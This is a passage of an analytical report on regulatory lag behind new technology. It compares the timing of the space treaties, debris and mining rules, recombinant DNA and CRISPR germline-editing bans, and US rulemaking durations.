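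The third reading is that the real lag was about six years, because the treaty mostly restated what states had agreed in 1963. This is nearly right about the treaty's content. All of the Declaration's principles reappear in the treaty, often almost word for word, and the ban on weapons of mass destruction repeats the October resolution. UNOOSA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States in the Exploration* describes the treaty as "largely based" on the Declaration with "a few new provisions". The main additions were the ban on military activity on the Moon and the right to visit other states' bases there.

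But a General Assembly resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, and Senator Albert Gore Sr. warned that states which voted against a resolution would not accept it as law. The 1963 texts therefore do not count as binding rules, and neither does the voluntary limit on leaded petrol. That limit probably delayed binding regulation, whereas the 1963 texts gave the treaty's negotiators most of a finished draft.

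A binding rule on one space hazard arrived within six years of Sputnik, when the test ban of August 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in space. Thirteen months earlier, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific had damaged several satellites, but the main reason for the ban was fallout from tests in the atmosphere.

After Sputnik, it took 6.2 years to agree on the principles, mainly because of the Cold War. Another 2.4 years passed before President Johnson proposed a treaty, and the approaching Moon landing seems to have helped prompt him. Negotiation and approval then took only 0.7 years.

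These figures allow a rough estimate of how a faster space race would have affected the treaty's timing. If the Moon landing marks maturity, spaceflight took 11.8 years to mature and the technical gap was 0.8. At twice the speed, astronauts would have landed in about September 1963. If the political quarrel and the final negotiation had still taken 6.9 years together, with no wait between them, the treaty would have opened for signature in 1964, about a year after the landing, and the gap would have been 1.2. The estimate is uncertain because a faster race might have frightened the two governments into agreement sooner or made them more hostile.

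The result also depends on using the Moon landing to mark maturity. If maturity instead means launching a thousand satellites in a year, spaceflight took 63 years to reach it, and the treaty came only 15 per cent of the way through that period.

### Four more treaties and then none

COPUOS produced four more treaties in the next thirteen years. The dates come from UNOOSA's *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020), ESA's *Treaties and Agreements* and Lewik's *timeline of the documents*, except those of the Liability Convention, which are public record.

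| Treaty | Opened for signature | Years after Sputnik | Further years to enter into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | January 1967 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Rescue Agreement | April 1968 | 10.5 | 0.6 |
| Liability Convention | March 1972 | 14.5 | 0.4 |
| Registration Convention | January 1975 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Moon Agreement | December 1979 | 22.2 | 4.6 |

The first three additions to the 1967 treaty, on rescue, liability and registration, filled in what it had left general. Dembling reports that by October 1965 negotiators had virtually agreed on a rescue text and had made considerable progress on liability, yet the liability treaty took another six and a half years. Registration took even longer. States had been asked to report launches voluntarily since 1961, but this became a treaty obligation only under the 1975 convention, and only for the states that joined it. All three subjects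 went through the same committee under the same consensus rule, so a fixed institutional pace can't explain the differences in timing.

The Moon Agreement failed in practice. It would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and required an international system for sharing them once mining became feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stay free to exploit those resources, and neither joined. The UN has produced no new space treaty in the 47 years since.

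For most of that time, there was no surge in use to respond to. The United Nations counts roughly 150 satellites launched a year from 1957 to 2012, a period that included the Moon landings and the building of the International Space Station. Capability therefore grew quickly during the early space race without a similar rise in the number of satellites launched each year. That number then rose from 210 in 2013 to 600 in 2019, 1,200 in 2020 and 2,470 in 2022, an almost twelvefold increase in nine years.

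Private companies account for most of the increase. SpaceX launched more than 130 rockets in 2024, about as many as the whole world did in 1967. By early 2025 ground stations were tracking about 40,000 objects in orbit. About 11,000 of these were working satellites, and most of the rest were debris.

### Debris and commercial satellites

Orbital debris has a clearer history of warning and harm than nuclear weapons in orbit. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, calculated that collisions between satellites would create fragments that caused further collisions. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, which left more than 3,000 trackable pieces. In February 2009 an American communications satellite collided with a dead Russian one.

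The UN has responded with voluntary guidelines. COPUOS agreed a set on limiting debris in 2007 and a wider set on the long-term sustainability of space activities in 2019. At the legal subcommittee's 2026 session, the Czech Republic was still encouraging states to contribute to a compendium of their debris standards, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. At the same session, a delegate presenting NASA's lunar plans said that the existing legal framework was effective and that further binding agreements were unnecessary.

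The 1967 Outer Space Treaty made states responsible for private activities in space when there were hardly any, and that duty now covers every commercial satellite whose home state has joined the treaty. But the victim of a collision in orbit must prove that the other side was at fault, and if a small fragment caused the damage, the victim usually cannot identify its owner. Liability after a collision also does little to reduce a risk that thousands of operators create together.

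Binding rules on debris have come from national governments instead. France regulates its space operators under a 2008 law. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, voted in September 2022 to require satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of ending their missions. An earlier guideline had allowed 25 years. The vote came a little over three years after SpaceX launched the first 60 satellites of its Starlink internet network.

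National laws have also filled the gap on mining. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 gave companies rights to resources they extract in space, and Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that NASA launched in 2020, accept such extraction as compatible with the 1967 treaty. Sixty-one countries had joined the accords by January 2026, according to *Oman signed the Artemis Accords* (2026).

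The European Commission proposed an EU Space Act in June 2025 because member states had thirteen national approaches. The Act would set common requirements on collision avoidance, debris, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and would cover foreign operators that sell services in Europe. It would apply from January 2030, nearly eleven years after the first Starlink launch.

### One committee, two outcomes

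COPUOS had 28 members when it drafted the 1967 treaty, and UNOOSA's *Members of the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* now puts the number at 104. The committee still works by consensus, so many more members can now block an agreement. *Is COPUOS at a turning point* (Jenet, Schuman and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions from the dawn of the space age as under growing pressure to keep pace.

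The number of countries negotiating may matter less than the main powers' loss of a shared interest. The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, yet in April 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution there that would have reaffirmed the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Limits on commercial satellites would also cost companies and their governments money, while the 1967 ban cost almost nobody anything.

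The fixed-time hypothesis does badly if it means that a treaty takes about ten years from the moment a problem appears. Debris still has no treaty, 48 years after the 1978 warning and 17 years after the 2009 collision. It is too early to tell for large satellite networks, because the tenth anniversary of the first Starlink launch is in 2029. The hypothesis is also wrong about where the delay occurs. Once the two superpowers agreed on what they wanted, drafting and voting took less than nine months, so that part of F can be very small.

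The technical-pace hypothesis fits the last year or so before the 1967 treaty, when the approaching Moon landing gave negotiators a deadline. It fails for treaties since 2013, as launches have multiplied without a new one. It fits national regulation better. The American five-year rule came soon after the surge began, and it needed a vote of four commissioners from one government rather than the consent of a hundred governments. A technology that spreads faster may therefore get national rules sooner but not a treaty, which is a poor outcome for a hazard like debris that crosses borders.

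## Paired cases: recombinant DNA and CRISPR germline editing

The 1967 space treaty is a poor guide to regulating techniques that thousands of laboratories can use, because two governments controlled spaceflight when they negotiated it. Recombinant DNA and CRISPR offer a better comparison. Both are methods of altering genes. Molecular biologists introduced them forty years apart, and each time scientists in the field were among the first to ask for limits. If the lag before regulation depends on how fast a technology matures, that should be easier to see in this pair than in a comparison of cars with thalidomide.

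### The two techniques

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes that recognise particular sequences and joining pieces from different organisms. They usually put the result into a bacterium, which copies the DNA every time it divides. Paul Berg's team at Stanford University reported the first such molecules in October 1972. Some of the DNA came from a virus that causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that a bacterium carrying it might escape and infect people.

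In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Scientists meeting at Asilomar in California in February 1975 agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These required stricter containment for riskier experiments but bound only researchers who took NIH money. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, report that nearly everyone else in universities and industry complied voluntarily.

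CRISPR edits DNA in place. The researcher makes a short strand of RNA that matches the target sequence, and this strand guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to that sequence in the genome. The enzyme then cuts the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it either disables the gene or copies in a new sequence supplied by the researcher. To target a different gene, a laboratory needs only a new guide strand, which it can order by post.

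In most medical uses of CRISPR, doctors edit blood cells or other body cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or early embryos, and a child who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to descendants. Most rules distinguish editing embryos for laboratory research from heritable editing, in which a doctor transfers the embryo to a womb.

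Some of the same people took part in both debates. Berg and the biologist David Baltimore signed the 1974 letter and, in March 2015, a statement that discouraged any attempt at heritable editing for the time being.

### CRISPR from 2012 to 2026

| Date | Years after demonstration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 0 | First demonstration that researchers can program CRISPR to cut chosen DNA |
| April 2015 | 2.8 | First report of edited human embryos |
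| Early December 2015 | 3.4 | First international summit |
| 18 December 2015 | 3.5 | US budget rider becomes law |
| November 2018 | 6.4 | He Jiankui announces the birth of edited twins |
| December 2020 | 8.5 | China passes a criminal ban, in force from March 2021 |
| July 2021 | 9.0 | World Health Organization publishes its framework |
| December 2023 | 11.4 | US approval of the first CRISPR therapy |
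| August 2025 | 13.1 | First company announces plans for edited babies |
| July 2026 | 14.1 | Japan passes a criminal ban |

Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues demonstrated CRISPR on DNA in a test tube, and within about six months several teams had used it to edit human cells. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) traces what followed in China. Two Chinese institutions produced the first genome-edited monkeys in 2014. In 2015 Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University edited human embryos that hospitals had discarded because they could not develop into babies. The team targeted the gene whose faults cause beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder.

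Scientists disagreed about Huang's experiment. Doudna argued that editing the human germline would do more harm than good, while the Harvard stem cell biologist George Daley pointed out that Huang had kept to the usual 14-day limit on embryo research. Hardly anyone defended heritable editing. The organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing, in Washington that December, supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed any resulting pregnancy until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and there was broad agreement to go ahead.

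*US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that a House spending bill introduced on 17 June, two months after Huang's paper, would stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to evaluate products that involve such editing. The provision, called a rider because it is attached to a budget bill, became law in December.

Nobody in the United States may test a drug or biological product on people without first filing an application with the FDA. The rider forbids the agency to acknowledge any application that involves a heritably modified embryo, so the application can never take effect. Walters and colleagues conclude that this amounts to a ban on heritable editing. The rider also blocks mitochondrial replacement, which uses a donor's egg to avoid certain inherited diseases, although this was not its original target.

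In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to make them resistant to HIV, which their father carried. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, under Article 336 of the existing criminal code. China then added a specific offence to the same article. It covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in people or animals, according to the wording quoted in BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

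International bodies produced advice. In 2019 Charpentier, Berg and other scientists called for a moratorium on heritable editing, although the organisers of a second summit had just said it was time to define a path towards clinical trials. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up a committee after He's announcement and published a framework in 2021. Its recommendations included trial registries, a confidential way to report malpractice and a review after three years. No review had appeared by the end of 2025, according to *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* (2026).

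In May 2025 three associations of gene-therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. In August NPR (2025) interviewed the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, whose new company, Manhattan Project, was the first to announce publicly that it wanted to create gene-edited babies. Tie closed it within months and started another, Origin Genomics. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a critical account from the advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, describes how Tie hopes to get around the federal ban with state "Right to Try" laws, which let some patients use treatments the FDA has not approved. It is unclear whether such laws could apply to an embryo. Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that by September 2026 the company was trying to show that the benefits of its method outweigh the risks.

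The technique has improved in the meantime. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes work on embryos with base editing, a newer method that may make it possible to engineer them. Base editing changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, and it often works better than the original form of CRISPR.

Japan's parliament passed its law on 17 July 2026. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*, implanting an edited embryo in a person or an animal carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, but researchers must submit a plan to the government and wait 60 days before starting. Before the law passed, Japan had only guidelines, and Science Japan noted in December 2025 that breaking them carried no penalty.

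### Bans older than the technique

Many countries had banned heritable editing long before anyone could do it well. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, which also covers cloning, makes it a crime to alter the genetic information of human germline cells. Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of the same year did not allow the regulator to license treatments that alter the genes of an embryo. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 permits changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of descendants. (Neither Britain nor Germany has joined the convention.)

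These laws could cover CRISPR without anyone having predicted it, because they prohibited a result regardless of the method. For the same reason, Germany did not have to amend its law when base editing arrived.

Britain and Germany passed their 1990 laws largely in response to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had put human embryos in laboratories. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, so the laws came twelve years after that birth and about 22 years before the demonstration of CRISPR. Whether a law counts as early or late therefore depends on which technology it is measured against.

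American officials also took up the question early. In 1980 a researcher in Los Angeles, Martin Cline, prematurely tried to treat two patients abroad with genetically modified cells. In June 1983 Senator Mark Hatfield told the Senate that removing and replacing genes in sex cells would probably soon be possible. An easy method appeared about thirty years later, so some of the early attention came from overestimating how fast the technology would develop.

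Walters and colleagues trace the wording of one American rule. On 1 April 1985, three members of a working group under NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee drafted a paragraph over lunch. Under the revised version, the committee would "not at present entertain proposals for germ-line alterations" but would consider treatments that affect only the patient. The wording hardly changed until the committee's oversight role ended in April 2019, five months after He Jiankui's announcement.

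Like the 1976 guidelines, the paragraph bound only researchers with NIH funding. Walters and colleagues also think that the committee's offer to review gene therapy prevented the creation of a new regulatory agency for human genetics, which several congressional leaders wanted in the mid-1980s. The voluntary limit on lead in petrol had a similar effect in 1926, though the informal system for gene therapy at least let the public see each new kind of trial.

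The best count of existing rules comes from Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*. They surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five countries prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Fewer of these countries had rules on laboratory research. Of the 96, 56 had no policy on editing embryos for research, 23 prohibited it, 11 permitted it, and six had unclear policies, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

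Most of the bans on heritable editing came before He's work, and even before Huang's. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*, published in November 2014, describes a survey of fourteen countries that allowed research on human embryonic stem cells. Thirteen already prohibited germline modification. The exception was the United States, where the FDA regulated clinical trials and NIH restricted what it would review.

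The Center for Genetics and Society, whose staff helped write the 2020 survey, cites it to argue that there is no policy vacuum and that a global agreement may be within reach. The survey does show a near-consensus, but it counted guidelines, codes and treaties as well as statutes, and these differ greatly in force. It lists China among the countries with a ban, and in 2003 China's health ministry did prohibit genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. But the prohibition carried no specific criminal penalty, and He Jiankui went ahead anyway.

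*Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a 2024 review, makes nearly the opposite point, that existing written laws do not mention gene editing because the technology did not exist when legislators drafted them. This is true of the 1990 statutes, but it was already out of date for China when the review appeared. The omission also matters less than it seems, because a law can prohibit altering the germline without naming the tool.

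A broadly worded ban can forbid things that lawmakers later want to allow. Britain's ban also covered mitochondrial replacement, so Parliament had to make an exception, which took effect in 2015. Bennett Moses includes rules that cover too much among the legal problems she describes. Such breadth is easier to accept when almost nobody wants to do what the law forbids.

### Which rule to count

The lag for CRISPR germline editing can be almost any number, including a negative one, depending on which rule ends the count.

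| Rule | Years after the 2012 demonstration |
|---|---|
| NIH committee's refusal to consider proposals, 1985 | −27 |
| British and German statutes, 1990 | −22 |
| Oviedo Convention, 1997 | −15 |
| US budget rider, 2015 | 3.5 |
| Chinese criminal ban, 2020 | 8.5 |
| Japanese criminal ban, 2026 | 14.1 |

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA came 3.7 years after the first recombinant molecules, and the US rider came 3.5 years after the CRISPR demonstration. By these two figures, American institutions took about the same time in the 2010s as in the 1970s, which is what the fixed-time hypothesis predicts. China's ban came 8.5 years after the CRISPR demonstration, more than twice the NIH lag, and entered into force in March 2021, nearly nine years after the demonstration. Japan's lag is almost four times the NIH lag.

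The match between 3.7 and 3.5 is probably a coincidence. The NIH guidelines were conditions on grants, so they don't count as a binding rule. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. Britain issued binding regulations in 1978 that required laboratories to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work, a lag of about six years.

The rider is an unusual statute because it restricts a federal agency rather than researchers, and it lasts only as long as the budget it belongs to. The House bill also dealt with a report on embryos with three genetic parents, and since the 1990s Congress had barred federal health money for research that destroys embryos. So the politics of embryo research mattered at least as much as CRISPR. Attaching a sentence to a budget is also about the quickest way for Congress to make law, so the rider is little guide to how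 long a full statute would take.

Congress has had to keep renewing the rider. Roll Call's *lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that the chairman of the relevant House subcommittee left it out of the 2020 budget, then accepted its return in committee. Representative Nita Lowey objected that the rider denied review regardless of a case's merits. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, defended it as bringing the United States closer to most other developed countries. The House bill for fiscal 2027 contains the same provision, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*. If Congress left the rider out, the FDA could consider applications again but would not have to approve them.

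China's lag is more informative because it has two parts. For the first 6.4 years, nobody was known to have tried heritable editing. China then passed its ban 2.1 years after He's announcement. If the technique had matured twice as fast and the political response had taken the same time, the lag would have been 5.3 years instead of 8.5. Such a lag has a fixed part of about two years and a larger part that shrinks as the technology speeds up.

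Japan had the same warning on the same day but took 7.6 years to act. The fixed part of the lag therefore differed by more than five years between two countries facing the same technology. Japan had less reason to hurry, since the scandal had happened elsewhere and its own guidelines already forbade the practice. Even so, an estimate of the fixed years based on one country's response could be badly wrong for another.

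When a single clinic can use a technique, the slowest country to regulate it may matter more than the typical one. Most rich countries already had a ban on germline editing when CRISPR appeared, but the first edited children were born in China, where the ban was weak. Zou and colleagues report that some critics called He Jiankui's work "ethical dumping", the practice of moving experiments to places with looser rules. It is hard to know whether a clearer Chinese law would have stopped him, since the general law on unlicensed medicine was already enough to send him to prison.

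### How fast each technique matured

CRISPR matured no faster than recombinant DNA, measured by the time to the first approved product. The FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria in October 1982, ten years after Berg's paper. It approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy, on 8 December 2023, 11.4 years after the demonstration and three weeks after Britain approved it. Casgevy treats sickle cell disease by editing the patient's own blood stem cells, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

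But CRISPR reached patients sooner. Volunteers first received the bacterial insulin in July 1980, 7.8 years after the first recombinant molecules. Doctors at West China Hospital first treated a lung cancer patient with CRISPR-edited immune cells in October 2016, after 4.3 years. Under the technical-pace hypothesis, the 3.7-year lag for the NIH guidelines implies the following lags for CRISPR.

| Measure of maturation | Recombinant DNA | CRISPR | Predicted lag for CRISPR |
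|---|---|---|---|
| First use in people | 7.8 years | 4.3 years | 2.0 years |
| First approved product | 10.0 years | 11.4 years | 4.2 years |

The fixed-time hypothesis predicts 3.7 years on either measure. The rider's 3.5 years is close to that and not far from the 4.2 predicted by the own-pace hypothesis, so the product measure can't distinguish between them. The first-use measure favours the fixed-time hypothesis, because CRISPR reached people in little more than half the time recombinant DNA took, yet the American rule came hardly any sooner. The lag elasticity on that measure is about 0.1. If the Chinese or Japanese ban is used instead of the American rule, CRISPR got its rule later than recombinant DNA despite being faster, which neither hypothesis predicts.

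The difference in laboratory uptake was probably even larger. In the early 1970s only a few groups could make recombinant molecules, and many had to purify the DNA-cutting enzymes themselves. Laboratories that adopted CRISPR in 2013 already had cheap DNA sequencing and could buy most of what they needed. By 2018 Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA samples to researchers, had sent out more than 100,000 CRISPR samples.

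If, for illustration, CRISPR spread through laboratories five times as fast as recombinant DNA had, the technical-pace hypothesis would predict a new rule about nine months after the demonstration, in the spring of 2013. No major government passed one then. The rider came 3.5 years after the demonstration, so almost five times as much of the spread would have happened before the rule as in the 1970s. On this measure the fixed-time hypothesis does much better, at least for countries that had no earlier ban.

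It is not obvious which measure of maturation time is right. The years to an approved product include clinical trials and the regulator's own review, which take time however quickly scientists make discoveries. A comparison based on products could therefore make regulation seem to keep up with technology when regulation had also delayed the products.

Uptake has the reverse problem, because governance can affect it. The 1974 letter asked scientists to stop some experiments and the 1976 guidelines made others expensive, which accounts for part of the slow spread of recombinant DNA. Nobody asked laboratories to stop using CRISPR on ordinary cells. This difference fits Jasanoff's argument that law helps shape technical change.

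Neither measure captures the use that most of the rules concern. The first known births from edited embryos came 6.4 years after the demonstration. The American rule came in about half that time, the Chinese rule took a third longer than the births, and the Japanese rule took more than twice as long as the births. Recombinant DNA has no equivalent date, because the harmful escape that scientists feared in the 1970s did not happen.

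### What else differed between the two cases

People wanted rules for the two technologies for different reasons. With recombinant DNA they feared an accident, so the rules called for sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. Laboratories could gather evidence about that risk within a few years. Walters and colleagues note that by 1982 the work had proved generally safe and NIH had relaxed many of its requirements. With germline editing, safety is only part of the objection. Many people also think it is wrong to change the genes of descendants who cannot consent, and experiments can't resolve that moral question.

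Control over the work had also spread. In the mid-1970s NIH paid for much of the relevant American research and could set terms without asking Congress. By 2018 anyone with a fertility clinic and a modest budget could attempt germline editing, and conditions on American grants did not bind a researcher in Shenzhen. The speed of the 1976 guidelines may therefore reflect NIH's control of the money more than how fast governments work.

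When CRISPR arrived, institutions that could govern it already existed, including some that recombinant DNA had helped to create. The FDA could require an application for any clinical trial, and Britain's embryo regulator licensed an editing experiment in February 2016 under a 1990 law. Britain's main lag for CRISPR was the time its officials needed to decide on a licence. The second technology in a family may be easier to govern than the first, however fast it develops, and this pair of cases can't distinguish that advantage from a real change in how fast institutions act.

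Demand was also weak. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few of them lose much under a ban on editing. Demand may grow as companies seek customers and the method improves. Some professional guidance has already softened. Zou and colleagues report that the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in 2021, and that South African guidelines of May 2024 were more encouraging than those of other countries.

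Evidence about safety in edited children will also come slowly. An unintended change to an embryo's DNA could cause disease in middle age or affect only the next generation, and faster editing won't make that evidence available sooner. Companies that want to offer the procedure in the next few years will ask regulators to decide long before the twins He Jiankui edited, now eight, are old enough to have children.

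## Statistics on how long rulemaking and treaty negotiation take

In several of the case histories, governments took only a year or two to make the rule, after a much longer wait. Studies of many American regulations and international treaties give a better idea of how long this last stage usually takes and whether it has been getting longer.

### Which steps have a minimum length

American statutes often leave the details to an agency, which settles them through "notice-and-comment" rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites anyone to comment. It then publishes a final rule, which has the force of law, though opponents can challenge it in court. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists the few waiting periods the law requires.

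*Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) describes the equivalent steps for a treaty. Negotiators at a conference adopt a text by a two-thirds vote unless they agree on another method. Delegates sign it, and each government then decides whether to ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty usually enters into force once a stated number of countries have ratified.

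| Step | Legal minimum | What else decides its length |
|---|---|---|
| US rule: study and drafting | None | The agency's priorities, the evidence, White House review |
| US rule: public comment | No set length | How many people object |
| US rule: final text | None | The objections, the risk of losing in court |
| US rule: delay before taking effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Agencies can waive it in an emergency |
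| Treaty: preparation and negotiation | None | Relations between the main powers |
| Treaty: ratification | None | Governments and parliaments |
| Treaty: delay before entry into force | Set by each treaty, often 90 days | Nothing |

A major rule is, roughly, one that affects the economy by at least $100 million a year. The law requires only a few months of either process. The rest depends on decisions by officials, politicians and judges, so both processes could in principle be much shorter.

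### Has American rulemaking slowed?

Many legal scholars share Marchant's view that American rulemaking has ossified. If they are right, the part of the governance lag that doesn't depend on the technology's pace has been growing.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee examined the claim using 2,718 final rules issued between 1950 and 1990 by the US Interior Department, which manages federal land, parks and wildlife. They measured the time from proposal to final rule and compared proposals made before 1976, when ossification had supposedly not yet set in, with later ones.

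The department did slow down from 1976. Before then, it finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them and about 90 per cent within a year. Afterwards, it finished about 40 per cent within 200 days and 65 per cent within a year, and took about two years to reach 90 per cent. But it also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year and still completed nearly nine in ten of its proposals. Only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more.

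Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem was weak. Some of the extra time may have improved the rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because officials had begun to answer the public's comments, all of which they could dispose of in one sentence in 1959.

The slowdown is small compared with the lags in the case histories. The median rose from under 200 days to between 200 days and a year, which would barely change a lag of several decades.

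Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had tested the wrong rules. He argued that most rules are routine, and that nobody thinks routine rules have ossified. He saw the problem in the hundred or so rules a year with large economic effects, especially where the stakes are high and people disagree.

He also objected that the measurement starts too late. Courts expect a proposal to be close to the final rule, so agencies do most of the work before they publish anything. He cited Wendy Wagner and colleagues, who studied 90 EPA rulemakings and found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and 1.5 years afterwards. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that a rule which took two years after its proposal took about seven in total.

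The objection to how the time is measured is right, but extrapolating from Wagner's figures is doubtful because they come from limits on toxic air pollution, which need a great deal of science and face well-funded opponents. Officials are unlikely to have spent four years preparing a typical rule on hunting seasons or park signs. Yackee and Yackee also acknowledge that agencies may have stopped proposing the rules they expected to be hardest, a gap in the evidence that neither side can fill.

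Pierce prefers to compare modern rulemaking with the period before 1906, when courts rarely reviewed agencies' actions. In 1852 Congress set up a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. The board had to give reasons for its actions but did not have to follow any other procedure, and no court could overrule it. Within five years it had taken the steps that cut explosions by 80 per cent. The modern road safety agency once took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard.

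The steamboat board shows that a regulator can work fast without courts and consultations. But Congress created the board 45 years after steamboats began carrying paying passengers in 1807, and before then had passed only a weak safety law, in 1838. That lag is about as long as the lags for leaded petrol or CFCs.

### Major rules and slow agencies

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, studied 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014, the kind of rule Pierce had in mind. It counted from each rule's first appearance in the government's published agenda, which usually comes before the proposal. The median was 401 days. Almost half of the rules took less than a year, and 11 per cent took more than five years.

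This median suggests that not all important rules are slow, but times varied widely between agencies. The office that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, typically took just over a year, while EPA's air office took two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, issued only four major rules in the decade, and they took about ten years each. A rule can have a large economic effect by directing payments to hospitals or by making an industry spend money, and opponents have much more reason to fight the second kind. Most rules on dangerous technologies are of the second kind, so the slow agencies are a better guide to how long they take.

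GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) has the most detailed figures for a slow agency. The 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took an average of seven years and nine months from the first public sign that work had begun. Just over three of those years came after the proposal, so a study that measured only from the proposal would have missed more than half the time.

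| Rules | Count starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, before 1976 | Proposal | 80% within 200 days |
| Interior Department, 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within a year |
| Major federal rules, 2005–2014 | First entry on the agenda | Median 401 days |
| EPA air pollution rules in Wagner's study | Start of work | Average 5.5 years |
| OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public notice of work | Average 7.8 years |

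Even the earliest of these starting points leaves out the years when a hazard existed but no agency was working on it. By GAO's count, OSHA's 1986 revision of the asbestos standard took 2.6 years, but British factory inspectors had described the harm from asbestos in 1898.

The individual standards give little evidence that fast-changing technology is what makes rules slow. The standards for scaffolds on building sites (19 years) and for stairways and ladders (13 years) were among the slowest, though this equipment had hardly changed in decades. Experts and officials told GAO that the main causes were the number of required procedures, the high standard of proof that courts demand and shifts in the agency's own priorities. When OSHA moved staff to one urgent standard, work on others stalled, as in the simple model's queue, where extra hazards lengthen the wait for all of them.

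OSHA's rules may take longer when a technology spreads faster, because courts have held that the agency must show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. Its staff have to visit workplaces that use the substance or machine, and they can enter only if the employer agrees. A survey of an industry needs White House approval, which takes at least a year. If a technology has reached thirty industries by the time OSHA starts work, the agency has far more to study than if it had reached three. Faster spread could also leave more people exposed in the meantime.

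OSHA's standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, so the process did not slow steadily. Congress and the courts seemed able to shorten it. The nine standards for which they set a timetable took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. Some of that difference may be due to selection, since Congress presumably sets deadlines for rules it already considers urgent, and it exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. Agencies also miss most of their deadlines. Pierce reports that EPA met only 17 per cent of the 328 in the Clean Air Act.

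The fastest of the 58 standards, which set new exposure limits for chemicals, took 15 months, and a court later struck it down. The ergonomics standard, which was meant to prevent injuries from repetitive work, took more than eight years before Congress overturned it. The time to a final rule can make governance look faster than it is, because a rule that is later struck down or overturned leaves the hazard in place.

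### Rules made in an emergency

American agencies can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking comments if they find "good cause", for instance because a delay would harm the public. They can then ask for comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. They issued between three and ten such rules a year from 2013 to 2019, 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. Agencies issued 55 of the 128 in response to COVID-19.

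The health department declared a public health emergency on 31 January 2020, and by April it had issued a major rule relaxing the conditions for Medicare and Medicaid payments. So although the median major rule takes more than a year, officials can issue one in less than three months when they have the legal power and want to use it.

Agencies issued the 55 pandemic rules quickly, but only 18 of them (33 per cent) included information on their expected economic effects, compared with 93 per cent of similar rules issued before and after the emergency. Agencies asked for comments on nearly all the rules they had issued this way, but for more than half of them they never issued a revised final rule, so many people who commented got no formal reply.

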